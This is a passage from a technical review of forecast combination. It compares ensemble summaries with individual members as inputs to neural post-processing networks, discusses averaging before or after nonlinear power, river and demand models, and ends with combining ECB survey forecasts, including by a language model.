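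If the encoder output each member's temperature and its square, averaging these over the members would determine the ensemble's mean and variance, and the decoder would have the same information as EMOS. The encoder can also learn quantities that can't be computed from summaries of each variable alone, such as the share of members with both a clear sky and light wind. Höhlein and colleagues tried pooling by averages, by extremes and by weighted averages whose weights depend on the members. The choice made little difference, and they used the weighted averages.

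In set pooling, the members meet only at the pooling step. The set transformer lets them affect one another earlier, through attention. The network computes three lists of numbers for each member: a query, a key and a value. It compares the member's query with the keys of all the members and converts the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the values and adds the result to the member's own numbers. In matrix form, with one row per member, the weighted average is

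$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V ,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key and the softmax function produces the weights. A 13 °C member can therefore count differently when it is alone than when ten others agree with it. Changing the order of the members only changes the order of the rows, so the result after pooling is the same. Höhlein and colleagues' transformer repeats the attention step three times before it pools the members.

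### Gusts in Germany and temperatures in Europe

Höhlein and colleagues ran the comparison on two sets of station data. The wind data cover gusts at 175 German stations, with a 20-member ensemble on a 2.8 km grid. The researchers trained their models on data from December 2010 through 2014, chose settings on 2015 and tested on 2016. The members come from four slightly different model configurations, so they are only approximately interchangeable.

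The temperature data cover 117 stations in central Europe and come from ECMWF. Training used 11-member hindcasts, and the tests used four later years of 11-member hindcasts and the 51-member operational forecasts from 2017 and 2018.

Each method had two versions. One produced a logistic distribution, which has a single peak. The other used the Bernstein quantile network, which Bremnes introduced in 2020. It builds the forecast's quantiles from polynomials, so it can represent two peaks. To reduce the influence of chance in training, Höhlein and colleagues trained 20 networks of each kind, combined the forecasts of ten drawn at random and repeated the draw 50 times.

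The table gives the CRPS in metres per second for gusts and in degrees for temperature. A range means the two versions of a network scored differently.

| Forecast | Raw ensemble | EMOS | Network with summaries | Set pooling | Set transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gusts, 6 hours | 1.31 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gusts, 18 hours | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Temperature, 24 hours, 11 members | 1.21 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
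| Temperature, 120 hours, 11 members | 1.54 | 1.25 | 1.19–1.20 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Temperature, 24 hours, 51 members | 1.21 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Temperature, 72 hours, 51 members | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Temperature, 120 hours, 51 members | 1.38 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

Replacing EMOS with a network that uses ensemble summaries lowered the error by 10% for gusts at 6 hours and by 18% for temperature at 24 hours. This gain comes from the extra variables, the nonlinear formulas and the shared training across stations, not from the individual members, because the network receives only their means and one standard deviation. Giving the network every member as well changed the score by 0.01 or less in nearly every comparison.

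The exception is the set transformer at 24 hours with 51 members, which had 3% less error than the network with summaries. With logistic output, its 96% prediction intervals were also narrower (5.10 degrees against 5.48) and contained a share of outcomes closer to 96%. But the gain may not come from the shape of the temperature ensemble. Only the transformers made use of the forecasts of water in the atmosphere, and Höhlein and colleagues suggest this may partly explain how well the transformers carried over to the larger ensemble.

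### Scrambling everything except one statistic

Höhlein and colleagues then examined which features of an ensemble the trained set networks relied on. They took one input variable at a time and replaced each test case's ensemble for that variable with the one from another, randomly chosen case. The resulting rise in CRPS showed how much the network depended on the variable.

Next they scrambled the variable again but preserved one statistic. To preserve the mean, for example, they ranked the test cases by the variable's ensemble mean, divided them into 100 groups of equal size and exchanged ensembles only within a group. Each case then received an ensemble with almost the right mean but with the spread and shape of another day. The share of the lost skill that the statistic restores is

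$$1-\frac{\text{rise in CRPS with the statistic preserved}}{\text{rise in CRPS with everything scrambled}} .$$

If complete scrambling raised a network's CRPS from 0.80 to 1.20, and scrambling with the mean preserved raised it only to 0.82, preserving the mean would have prevented 95% of the increase. The researchers repeated the test with the maximum, minimum, standard deviation, interquartile range, range, skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) and kurtosis (a measure of heavy tails).

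For most auxiliary variables, such as the ground temperature in the gust forecasts, the mean restored nearly all the lost skill. For wind speed at 850 hPa, roughly 1.5 km up, it restored much of the loss but not all. No single statistic was enough for the variable being forecast, either for gusts or for temperature at 24 hours, though the temperature mean restored more as the lead time grew. This agrees with the finding of *Comparing the ensemble mean and the ensemble standard deviation as inputs* that the spread loses value relative to the mean at longer lead times.

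The result for the forecast variable does not imply that a network needs all the members, because Höhlein and colleagues preserved only one statistic at a time. The mean and standard deviation together might be nearly sufficient. The scores suggest they are, because the network with summaries receives exactly those two numbers for the forecast variable and almost matches the set networks. The test also measures the information a trained network uses, which may be less than the ensemble contains.

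### Other comparisons of members with summaries

Bremnes's original network received the members sorted from lowest to highest. Höhlein and colleagues compared it with a version that received the mean and standard deviation instead, and found the two equivalent.

In *Ensemble weather forecast post-processing with a flexible probabilistic neural network approach*, Mlakar, Merše and Faganeli Pucer (2023) switched their network's input from individual members to summary statistics. Their first network encoded each member separately and used attention to weight them. It had the lowest CRPS of all the methods in a benchmark comparison of European temperature forecasts. Their second network received only the ensemble mean and variance, and it lowered the CRPS from 0.988 to 0.940 when both networks output a normal distribution.

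Mlakar and colleagues also improved the training procedure, so the change in input may not account for all of that 5% improvement. They judged from further tests that the summaries did as well as the members or slightly better, with a similar number of parameters. Adding the minimum, maximum and median to the inputs made no difference.

Feik, Lerch and Stühmer (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, found a small advantage for using every member as an input over using the ensemble mean and standard deviation. They used a graph network, which passes information between linked points, and linked stations less than 100 km apart. In one version each point was a single member's forecast at a station, and in the other it was the mean and standard deviation of all the members' forecasts there. Their CRPS results are for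 51-member forecasts of temperature at 122 stations.

| Network | Input | 24 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRN | Summaries | 0.61 | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| Set pooling | All members | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1.14 |
| Graph network | Summaries | 0.62 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| Graph network | All members | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.09 |

At 24 hours, the graph network with all members was significantly better at half the stations than the one with summaries, and significantly worse at none. By 120 hours, it was significantly better at 12% of stations. The set transformer also had its only clear advantage at 24 hours, so attention between members may recover a little information at short range. But the two results are not independent, because both studies use the same benchmark data and share an author, Sebastian Lerch.

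Set pooling did badly at 120 hours in this study, where its 96% intervals contained only 78% of the outcomes. In Höhlein and colleagues' study, the same type of network matched the DRN at that lead time, so differences in training can have a larger effect than the choice between members and summaries as inputs.

### When the output is a corrected ensemble

Some networks output a set of corrected members instead of one distribution. PoET, the attention network mentioned earlier in connection with subseasonal forecasts, works this way and extends a design that Finn (2021) proposed in *Self-Attentive Ensemble Transformer*. Ben Bouallègue, Weyn and colleagues (2023), in *Improving medium-range ensemble weather forecasts with hierarchical ensemble transformers*, compared it with a much simpler correction that needs only the mean and each member's distance from it:

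$$\hat x_m=\alpha+\beta\,\bar x+\gamma\,(x_m-\bar x) .$$

For global temperature forecasts up to four days ahead, PoET and the simple correction both improved on the raw ensemble by roughly 20%, with PoET somewhat ahead. For rain, PoET improved on it by about 2% and the simple correction by about 1%. When Ben Bouallègue and colleagues gave PoET only the temperature forecasts, it kept about two thirds of its temperature lead over the simple correction. PoET also uses the surrounding map, whereas the simple correction adjusts each grid point separately, so the remaining lead cannot be attributed to attention between members.

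*Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* shows that part of such a gain can be an artefact of the score. Small ensembles score worse on the ordinary CRPS just because they are small, so researchers often train on an adjusted version,

$$\frac1M\sum_{k}|x_k-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{k\neq l}|x_k-x_l| ,$$

which removes this penalty if the members are independent draws from the forecast distribution. A correction that uses the ensemble mean breaks that condition. Each member helped to form the mean and so lies slightly closer to it than an independent draw would. Widening the ensemble therefore costs less in the first term than it earns in the second.

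The study works through an ideal case, a perfectly reliable ensemble of ten members with signal and noise of equal variance. This ensemble needs no correction, but the version of the simple formula with the lowest adjusted score stretches the members' distances from the mean by 23%. The expected score falls from 0.564 to 0.556, which looks like an improvement, but the same correction would make the spread of a very large ensemble 24% larger than the error of its mean.

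The effect also appeared in real forecasts of weekly temperature. A PoET network trained on nine members had a spread about 20% larger than its error. After the average bias was removed, the network seemed to improve the nine-member forecasts for weeks two to six. With 100 members from the same forecasting system, the corrected forecasts were apparently worse than the uncorrected ones. Höhlein and colleagues' networks avoid this problem because each outputs a single distribution, which the ordinary CRPS scores correctly.

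### Why the summaries do so well

Höhlein and colleagues call the near tie "baffling" because a meteorologist would expect the details of an ensemble to help in ambiguous weather. They offer two explanations.

There may be too little data. The 374,000 training cases for temperature come from 117 stations, so they cover only about 3,200 forecast dates, and stations share much of their weather on any one date. If one date in twenty had an unusually shaped ensemble, the network would train on about 160 such dates.

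Small ensembles also give poor estimates of the shape of the distribution they come from. If 11 members are drawn from a normal distribution, which has zero skewness, the usual estimate of skewness has a standard deviation of 0.66. With 51 members it is 0.33. A network trained on 11 members has therefore learned to treat the skewness it sees as mostly noise, and it may still do so when given a larger ensemble. Feik and colleagues, who also trained on 11 members, got better results by feeding the 51 members to their network in groups of ten or eleven and averaging the outputs.

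The finer shape of the ensemble's distribution may mean little. The perturbations that create the members may give a realistic centre and a usable spread, but also a tail or second cluster unrelated to what the atmosphere will do. More data would not help then, and the ensemble's design would need to change.

Mlakar and colleagues raise another possibility, that researchers have not yet found an efficient way to extract information from individual members. Chen, Höhlein and Lerch (2025) had a similar problem in *Learning low-dimensional representations of ensemble forecast fields using autoencoder-based methods*, when they tried to compress 50 forecast maps of Europe into a few numbers. In early trials, they gave all 50 maps to a standard compression method as one input, and it reproduced roughly the mean map and none of the differences between members. They recovered the differences by compressing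 each member separately or by using a network designed for unordered sets.

The tie might also arise because the uncertainty at these stations is close to normal. The mean and standard deviation would then be nearly sufficient, and even a perfect ensemble with unlimited data would produce a tie.

To distinguish between their two explanations, Höhlein and colleagues propose repeating the comparison on a simple simulated system that needs little computing. The experimenter could generate as many cases and members as needed. If the same equations produced both the ensemble and the outcome, the ensemble's shape would be meaningful by construction. If a set network then gained an advantage as the data grew, that would suggest the real studies had too little data. The experimenter could then add errors to the ensemble's equations and see how soon the advantage disappeared. If the methods tied even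 with perfect members and abundant data, that would suggest sufficiency or a weak network.

Nobody appears to have published this test. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, come closest in method. They trained networks on the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years of data from Lorenz-96, a standard 40-variable toy model of the atmosphere. But their networks forecast from the starting state and receive no ensemble, so the results do not show whether members or summaries make better inputs.

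### What station scores leave out

An average score over many stations and days can hide a real gain on rare days. Suppose a front will either reach a station by noon or miss it, making the temperature 7 °C or 13 °C with equal probability. A forecast that gives each value a probability of one half has a CRPS of 1.5 whichever occurs. The best normal distribution, centred on 10 °C, scores about 1.78 because it puts much of its probability on temperatures that will not occur. If one day in twenty were like this, recognising those days would lower the average CRPS by only 0.014. That difference is hardly visible in a table with two decimals, although the better forecast could matter a great deal to someone planning for such a day. A fair test would score these days separately, choosing them from the forecasts and not from the outcomes.

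Station scores also ignore how the weather at different places is related. Suppose half the members forecast heavy rain at each of two towns on the same river. The ensemble's chance of heavy rain in both towns is 50% if the same members forecast it at each, but zero if no member forecasts it at both. Each town's summaries and CRPS are the same in the two cases, but the flood risk differs. A network that outputs a separate distribution for each station loses this information even if it reads every member, and the forecaster has to reconstruct it in a further step.

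Howard and Barnes trained a network to generate 500-member forecasts of sea level at eight gauges on the US East Coast, two to twelve weeks ahead. The forecasts had a better CRPS than random draws from past years at every gauge and lead time. But they did worse than those draws at every lead time on the variogram score, which is based on the differences between pairs of places. In the Lorenz-96 experiments, extra training data did not close the gap between the two scores.

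The energy score, a common extension of the CRPS to several quantities at once, was barely sensitive to the joint structure in the sea-level forecasts. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues also used it as their joint score for PoET. PoET corrects whole members, so each one remains a complete map, but they applied the score to pairs of consecutive forecast times, not pairs of places.

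## Experiments that run each member through a model before averaging

A company that owns wind turbines can forecast its power output by running a wind forecast through a model that converts wind speed into electricity. With an ensemble of wind forecasts, it can average the members and run the model once, or run the model on every member and average the power figures. Forecasters of river flow, solar power and electricity demand face the same choice, as do researchers who use a neural network to correct a weather forecast. Unlike the combiners in the last two sections, which received all the members at once, the models in this section process one member at a time, and their outputs are then averaged.

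### Why the order matters

At low to moderate speeds, a turbine's power is proportional to the cube of the wind speed, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting methods. Suppose two equally likely members forecast winds of 6 and 10 m/s. The cube of their mean, 8, is 512, while their individual cubes, 216 and 1,000, average 608. A power forecast from the mean wind is therefore about 16% lower than the average of the two members' power forecasts.

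The general rule is called *Jensen's inequality*. If a curve bends upwards, so that each extra unit of input adds more output than the last, the average of the outputs is at least as large as the output at the average input, and if the curve bends downwards, it is at most as large. The gap grows with the curvature and with the variance of the members. For the cube, when the members lie symmetrically around their mean $\bar x$ with variance $V$, the gap is exactly $3\bar xV$, which here is $3\times8\times4=96$. With members at 7 and 9 m/s, the gap shrinks to 24, and the forecast from the mean wind is only 4.5% too low.

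The order makes no difference if the members agree, or if the model is a straight line over the range they cover.

A real turbine's power follows the cube of wind speed over only part of its range. The wind-power test in *GenCast* (2023), the paper on Google DeepMind's machine-learned weather ensemble, uses a standard power curve that starts at 3 m/s, reaches full output at 14 m/s and drops to zero at 25 m/s. The table simplifies this curve to a cube between 3 and 14 m/s and gives power as a share of the maximum.

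| Two wind forecasts (m/s) | Power at the mean wind | Mean of the two powers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 10 | 19% | 22% |
| 12 and 16 | 100% | 81% |
| 15 and 19 | 100% | 100% |
| 22 and 27 | 100% | 50% |

Near 14 m/s, where the turbine's power curve flattens out, using the ensemble's mean wind speed overestimates power instead of underestimating it as it does at lower speeds. Near the shutdown speed, the estimate can be wrong by half the turbine's capacity.

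These errors arise when the model is fixed. A model trained on past ensemble means and actual power output can learn to correct for the curvature. If the members were always 2 m/s above or below their mean, and the actual wind speed behaved like one of them, the average power would be $\bar x^3+12\bar x$, which a flexible model could learn from the mean alone. If the spread changed from day to day, the model would also need the variance. Running every member separately therefore matters most when the model is physical or was fitted to observed weather instead of forecasts.

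Solar forecasters have used both orders. *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (2025) converts every member to power with a chain of physical models for the sun's position, the panels' electrical behaviour and the inverter's losses. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Temporal Trajectories of Regional Power Production* (2019), which forecasts Germany's hourly solar output, reduces ECMWF's 50 members to their average before any modelling. A forecaster with past power records can also skip the physical conversion. *Improving Model Chain Approaches for Probabilistic Solar Energy Forecasting* (Horat, Klerings and Lerch, 2024) does this with a neural network that forecasts power directly.

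### One network for 51 temperature forecasts

In *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction*, Takuya Inoue and Takuya Kawabata of Japan's Meteorological Research Institute ran each member through a neural network. The Japanese global ensemble has 51 members on a 40 km grid, which is too coarse to represent the country's mountains. They used a convolutional network, which detects patterns across neighbouring points of a map. It takes seven maps from a single member, including temperature at several heights, air pressure and wind, and produces a map of surface temperature over central Japan on a 5 km grid.

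Inoue and Kawabata trained the network on control forecasts from 2017 to 2020 and tested it on forecasts from 2022, with lead times of up to five and a half days. They then used it without retraining to correct the control and each of the 50 perturbed members separately.

The control's root mean squared error fell by about 1.2 K, or 46%, and the CRPS of the whole ensemble fell by about 0.8 K, or 47%. The spread shrank by only 0.1 to 0.2 K. The raw ensemble had been overconfident, with temperatures often falling outside the range of its members, so these changes brought error and spread much closer together.

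Part of the network's gain came from terrain information, but a simple height adjustment gave a smaller improvement. For one forecast in June 2022, Inoue and Kawabata adjusted the control for altitude at the usual rate of 6 °C per kilometre, which lowered its error from 2.9 to 2.3 K. The network lowered it to 1.4 K.

### Smoothing a map and removing noise from it

If the members put a sharp front in slightly different places, averaging them blurs it into a gradual change of temperature over the whole area. Squared error favors this blurring because it penalizes a sharp front in the wrong place more than a gradual one.

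To separate blurring from other improvements, Inoue and Kawabata split each forecast's departures from the normal temperature into two parts. The first part, which they call information, follows the observed departures. If a forecast typically shows 3 degrees of every 4-degree departure that occurs, its information score is 0.75. The second part, noise, is uncorrelated with the observed departures.

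Averaging the members reduced both the noise and the information. The network reduced the noise more than averaging did, and it raised the information in the control forecast to about the level of other corrected 5 km forecasts. The mean of the corrected members still had less information than a single corrected run, so correcting the members first does not prevent averaging from smoothing the map.

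Averaging also helped more after correction than before. Departures in the raw ensemble mean correlated with the observed departures about as well as those in the raw control, but after correction the mean correlated better than the control. This would be expected if the raw members' errors were mostly shared, because averaging cannot remove shared errors. Once the network had removed many of them, a larger share of the remaining error differed between members and could cancel.

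A forecast for 13 February 2022 shows the combined effect of correcting the members and averaging them. The authorities had warned of heavy snow in the Tokyo area, but it did not come. In the raw ensemble mean from three and a half days ahead, the 2.5 °C line, which Inoue and Kawabata use to separate rain from snow, ran across the middle of the plain. The corrected control still put about half the plain below 2.5 °C. The mean of the corrected members accurately put almost all of it above 2.5 °C.

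The method did less well in the heatwave of 30 June 2022, when temperatures passed 39 °C. A few raw members had areas above 34 °C, but averaging removed them from the raw mean. The mean of the corrected members had such an area, though its peak was too low. Inoue and Kawabata attribute the remaining error to the network and the coarse forecasts it starts from, not to smoothing.

### Training on one member or on the mean

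Inoue and Kawabata also tested whether it matters which forecasts the network learns from. They trained one network on the control, one on perturbed member 10 and one on the mean of the ensemble, which had only 27 members in the training years. They applied each network to all 51 members separately. The CRPS and the error of the corrected mean were very similar for all three networks, with no statistically significant differences.

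The likely reason is that the network learns mainly the systematic errors that all members share. The ensemble mean contains the same errors, so the network can learn them from any of the three sources. The differences between members also remained after the correction. The control's error was about 0.14 K lower than the perturbed members' before the correction and 0.20 K lower after it. A network that had learned the control's peculiarities should have done much worse on the other members.

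The result suggests that a forecaster with interchangeable members needs only one network for all of them. However, it comes from one test year, one region and one type of network, and it does not prove that the three networks are equally good.

Sharma, Ghimire and Siddique (2021), in *Machine Learning for Postprocessing Ensemble Streamflow Forecasts*, ran 11 weather forecasts through a hydrological model of a small river in the eastern United States. They then trained a separate network to correct each member at each of seven lead times, 77 in all. The corrected forecasts were better than the raw river forecasts, especially several days ahead. But ten of the 11 members differ only in their perturbations, so ten networks at each lead time learned the same task, each from only six years of daily forecasts. One shared network could have learned from all ten members' forecasts, although members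 from the same day resemble each other and add less than new days would.

### The comparison Inoue and Kawabata left out

The obvious alternative to correcting all 51 members is to correct the mean map once, which takes a fifty-first of the computation. Inoue and Kawabata did not test this as a forecast. They trained a network on the ensemble mean but applied it to the individual members, because they wanted a corrected ensemble and correcting the mean would have produced only one map. They did compare the raw mean with the mean of the corrected members, but nearly all of that difference could come from the correction, whether it is done before or after averaging.

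For a single best temperature forecast, correcting the ensemble mean might do almost as well as correcting each member and then averaging. If the network mostly adds the same amount to every member at a given place, the order of correcting and averaging makes little difference. The training test suggests this is the case, since the errors the network corrects seem to be largely common to all members. However, the network is nonlinear and could treat the smoother mean map differently from the sharper maps of the members.

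Correcting each member has a clearer advantage over correcting the mean when users need probabilities or realistic maps. A corrected mean has no spread, and adding spread with a method such as EMOS would not restore the correlations between locations. Inoue and Kawabata's corrected members are still complete maps, and their variogram score fell by about 75%.

### A direct test with wind power

Casciaro, Ferrari and colleagues (2021), in *Novel strategies of Ensemble Model Output Statistics (EMOS)*, compared averaging before and after converting wind to power. They used several versions of EMOS to correct ECMWF's 51-member wind forecasts, up to two days ahead, for 69 weather stations in Italy. They then assumed a 2 MW turbine at each station, with a power curve that starts at about 3.5 m/s, reaches full output at 11.5 m/s and stops at 22 m/s. They calculated one power forecast from the mean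 of the corrected winds and another by converting each member to power and averaging the results.

Casciaro and colleagues were surprised to find "only very minor variations" between the two approaches, though they don't report separate scores. Correcting the wind forecasts mattered far more. In the first 24 hours, their best correction lowered the normalised absolute error of the power forecast from 1.04 to 0.69.

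The error measure may explain some of the tie. Averaging the powers gives the best forecast for squared error, but the median is best for absolute error. Suppose winds of 6, 8 and 10 m/s are equally likely and power is proportional to the cube of the wind speed. The cubes average 576, but their median is 512, which is also the cube of the mean wind, so the power at the mean wind is the better forecast for absolute error. The turbine's power curve also bends upwards at some speeds and downwards at others, so the errors from averaging the winds first can have opposite signs and cancel over a year. A company that pays heavily for large errors, or that wants the expected output of many turbines, could still do worse by averaging the winds first.

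### Power and demand models fitted to actual weather

Most energy studies run every member through the model without testing the mean as an input. They mainly examine at which stage to correct errors. *Evaluating Ensemble Post-Processing for Wind Power Forecasts* fitted wind power models to actual weather and then ran each ECMWF member through them, for a synthetic benchmark and two regions of Sweden. Correcting the power ensemble with EMOS improved the forecasts, while correcting only the weather beforehand did not always help. Correcting the power ensemble can reduce errors from the power model as well as from the weather forecast.

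One of the two main models was a linear regression on the weather variables. Averaging the members before or after running them through a linear model gives exactly the same mean forecast, so the 50-odd runs contributed only the spread. The other was a random forest, which is not linear, so the order could matter.

Ludwig, Arora and Taylor (2022), in *Probabilistic Load Forecasting Using Post-Processed Weather Ensemble Predictions*, forecast Britain's midday electricity demand in 2017 with a regression fitted to earlier years. The regression is linear in its inputs, but some inputs are nonlinear functions of the weather. One is the cooling power of the wind, which is zero above 18.3 °C and otherwise equals the square root of the wind speed times the number of degrees below 18.3. If the wind speed is 9 and two members forecast 16.3 and 20.3 °C, the values are 6 and 0, which average 3. The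 mean temperature, 18.3 °C, gives a value of 0, so the model would miss the extra demand for heating.

This input also depends on how temperatures and winds are paired. Ludwig and colleagues first corrected each weather variable separately and drew random combinations, which can pair a warm member's temperature with a cold member's wind. They then reordered the corrected values so that their ranks matched those of the raw members. The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand.

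| Weather used by the demand model | 1 day ahead | 6 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.71% | 6.87% |
| Raw members | 5.49% | 5.32% |
| Corrected separately | 5.40% | 5.42% |
| Corrected, with the ranks restored | 5.01% | 5.30% |
| Actual weather | 4.53% | 4.42% |

Restoring the ranks helped more than the correction did at one day ahead, but by six days the raw members performed just as well. In the Swedish and benchmark wind data, restoring such links had no noticeable effect. Ludwig and colleagues never gave the regression the mean weather, so their results show the value of good weather inputs, not the value of keeping the members separate.

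*Exploring Ensembles* describes recent work by Open Climate Fix, a British non-profit, with the country's electricity system operator. The non-profit's researchers ran 50 weather forecasts through their solar model, PVNet, and combined the outputs, which made the main forecast 5% more accurate. Here too, the researchers do not say whether the original forecast used the ensemble mean or a single run, so some or all of the gain may be the ordinary benefit of averaging.

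At an earlier step in the project, the researchers used only the 50 point forecasts from PVNet, and a range meant to contain 96% of outcomes contained 60%. Those forecasts vary with the weather, but solar output also varies under identical weather. Running every member through a model this way accounts for uncertainty in the weather but not for the model's own uncertainty.

### Rivers and rainfall

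River flow responds to rain in a strongly nonlinear way, because dry soil absorbs the first rain and wet soil sends most of the rest downstream. Averaging rainfall forecasts before running a river model can therefore hide a flood that one member's rain would cause. Averaging can also create a rainfall pattern that no member forecast. If one member has 40 mm on Monday and another has 40 mm on Tuesday, their mean has 20 mm on each day, and a river that floods after 40 mm in a day may not flood after two days of 20 mm.

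Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2021), in *A note on leveraging synergy in multiple meteorological data sets*, encountered this problem with three records of past rainfall for 531 American river basins. The records are distinguishable, and they are estimates, not forecasts. In 325 basins, two of them agreed better after the researchers shifted one by a day, because data providers define the calendar day differently.

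Kratzert and colleagues calibrated ten versions of a conventional river model on each of the three records and averaged the 30 simulated flows. Equal weights worked best, even compared with weights based on past performance. They also trained neural networks that received all three records at once and could learn when to rely on each. They report that in the median basin, the networks scored 0.82 with all three records and 0.77 with the best single record, on a scale where 1 is a perfect simulation and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. They did not train a network on the average of the three records, so it is unclear how much of the 0.05 gain came from keeping the records separate and how much came from having more of them.

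## Records from surveys, competitions and multi-model forecasts

Unlike most of the weather experiments, surveys and competitions involve forecasters who choose and change their own methods, and conditions that shift while they work. Their evidence is also messier, partly because the histories are short. The ECB's quarterly survey had run only about 110 times by mid-2026. Forecasters also join, skip rounds and leave, so the average covers different people from one quarter to the next. Researchers tend to try many combining methods on the same history, and some of these will beat the average by luck. If twenty methods were exactly as good as the average and their results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked better at the 5% significance level.

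### Trying to beat the average of the ECB's panel

The ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters includes forecasts one and two years ahead. According to the ECB, about 55 forecasters respond each quarter, most of them from financial institutions.

Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, tested whether any method beats the simple average of a panel of expert forecasts. They tried weights based on past performance, least-squares estimates of the optimal weights, Bayesian shrinkage of the weights, and trimmed means, which drop the most extreme forecasts. They also tried principal components, which replace the panel with a few series that capture most of its common movement. As in real forecasting, each method could use only data from earlier quarters. Few methods beat the average for growth and unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.

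Genre and colleagues then applied White's reality check, which corrects for the number of methods tried. It resamples the history many times to estimate how far the best method would beat the average by luck if no method were really better. After this correction, they warned against assuming that the gains would last. An earlier version by the same four economists, *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters* (Kenny, Genre and colleagues, 2010), had found the inflation gain significant even after correcting for the number of methods tried. Because the result weakened between the two versions, it is a poor basis for choosing a method.

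*No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees* (2021) examines a panel of forecasters so alike that there is little to gain from weighting them unequally. Their errors have similar variances and correlations centred on 0.995, and the record covers 35 quarters. If two forecasters' errors correlate at 0.995 and one has a standard deviation 1% larger than the other's, the optimal weights are 1.49 on the better forecaster and −0.49 on the other, but they lower the error variance by only 1% compared with equal weights. Estimating the weights from 35 independent quarters raises the error variance by about 3%. Chance alone would typically produce a 1.7% gap between the standard deviations of two equally good forecasters, enough to put a weight of more than 2 on whichever happened to be ahead.

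Methods that restrict the weights do better. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, computed optimal weights for the ECB survey's growth and inflation forecasts. They conclude that the approach is viable even with many forecasters if the weights are positive and sum to one.

*Double spike Dirichlet priors for structured weighting* (2020) shrinks the weights towards a simple structure when combining 23 forecasters' predictions of euro-area growth one year ahead. The data run from the survey's first round in 1999 to 2016. Over 69 quarters, the method had a root mean squared error of 1.450, against 1.502 for the simple average and 1.542 for a two-step lasso, which chooses weights adaptively. In mean squared error, the new method was 7% better than the simple average and the lasso was 5% worse.

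The new method's lead over the average could come from very few quarters. The average's squared errors add up to about 156 over the whole period, and the new method's add up to about 11 less. If the average missed by 6 points in one quarter of the 2008–09 recession and the new method missed by 5, that quarter would account for the entire difference.

One way to get around the short history is to learn from several forecasting problems at once. *Flexible global forecast combinations* (2022) treats each pairing of a variable and a horizon in the ECB survey as a separate task and learns weights across the tasks. This gives more cases, but they come from the same quarters, so one recession affects them all. For the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's American counterpart of the survey, *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) leaves out weighted combinations because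 the individual forecasters' track records are too short. Those forecasts are for calendar years, so each year adds only one new outcome.

### Forecasters who come and go

Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, count more than 130 forecasters who have taken part in the ECB survey. More than half do not respond regularly, and many stop responding for long stretches.

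Suppose three forecasters expect inflation of 1.8%, 2.0% and 2.8%, an average of 2.2%. If the third skips the next round and the others repeat their answers, the average falls to 1.9% although nobody has changed their mind. The spread also shrinks, so the panel appears more certain. Reusing the third forecaster's last answer would fix this case, but that answer wouldn't reflect any news since the last round. If the other two raised their forecasts by half a point, the third would probably have raised theirs too.

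Johnson and colleagues' method therefore infers the missing forecasts from those that arrived. Let $x_A$ be the forecasts received and $x_B$ the missing ones. The combined forecast of inflation $y$ is

$$p(y\mid x_A)=\int p(y\mid x_A,x_B)\,m(x_B\mid x_A)\,dx_B ,$$

where $m$ describes what the absent forecasters probably think, given the answers of the others. If the third forecaster usually stands 0.9 points above the other two, the method fills in a value near 2.8% in the quiet quarter and near 3.3% after the news. It is also less certain about a filled-in value than about a real answer. The high correlation between forecasters, which leaves so little to gain from weighting them, makes this step easier.

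Johnson and colleagues report more accurate point forecasts and much better calibrated distributions than equal weights gave on nearly 25 years of inflation forecasts. The gains were largest in volatile periods with high turnover.

The panel Johnson and colleagues tested is less realistic than the method. They kept the 16 forecasters with the most responses over the whole sample, but someone combining forecasts in 2005 could not have known who would still be responding in 2020. Regular respondents also had smaller errors than occasional ones. The main findings held when the panel was widened to 20, still a small fraction of everyone who has taken part.

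### Giving the panel to a language model

A language model can combine forecasts from a changing panel without estimating weights in advance. In *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, Ren and Wang (2025) used Qwen, a Chinese language model, to combine forecasts from the ECB survey. For each quarter, Qwen received the experts' forecasts, along with forecasts and outcomes for the previous three quarters, and returned one number. The prompt told it to favour experts with good records, correct for the experts' tendency to react late, and take account of the recent trend.

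For forecasts one year ahead, Qwen's percentage error was about 11% smaller than the simple average's. The gain was 23% for growth, 6% for unemployment and a statistically insignificant 3% for inflation. Two years ahead, the overall gain was 6% and not significant. The growth figure depends partly on the measure, because percentage errors become very large when growth is close to zero. Measured by absolute error, the gain for growth one year ahead was 12%.

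Ren and Wang expected the model to help most when the experts disagreed. They split the quarters at the median level of disagreement and found a gain of about 20% one year ahead in the quarters with more disagreement, against 4% in the others. But the difference was insignificant two years ahead. For growth at that horizon, the model did worse relative to the average as disagreement rose on a continuous measure. When DeepSeek, another Chinese model, replaced Qwen, the extra gain from disagreement was insignificant over the three variables together, though it did appear for unemployment.

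The design also gives the language models two advantages over the average that are unrelated to combining forecasts. The prompt names the quarter, and the models were trained on text written long after most of these quarters, so their forecasts may draw on memorized outcomes for the euro-area economy. Ren and Wang do not test for this.

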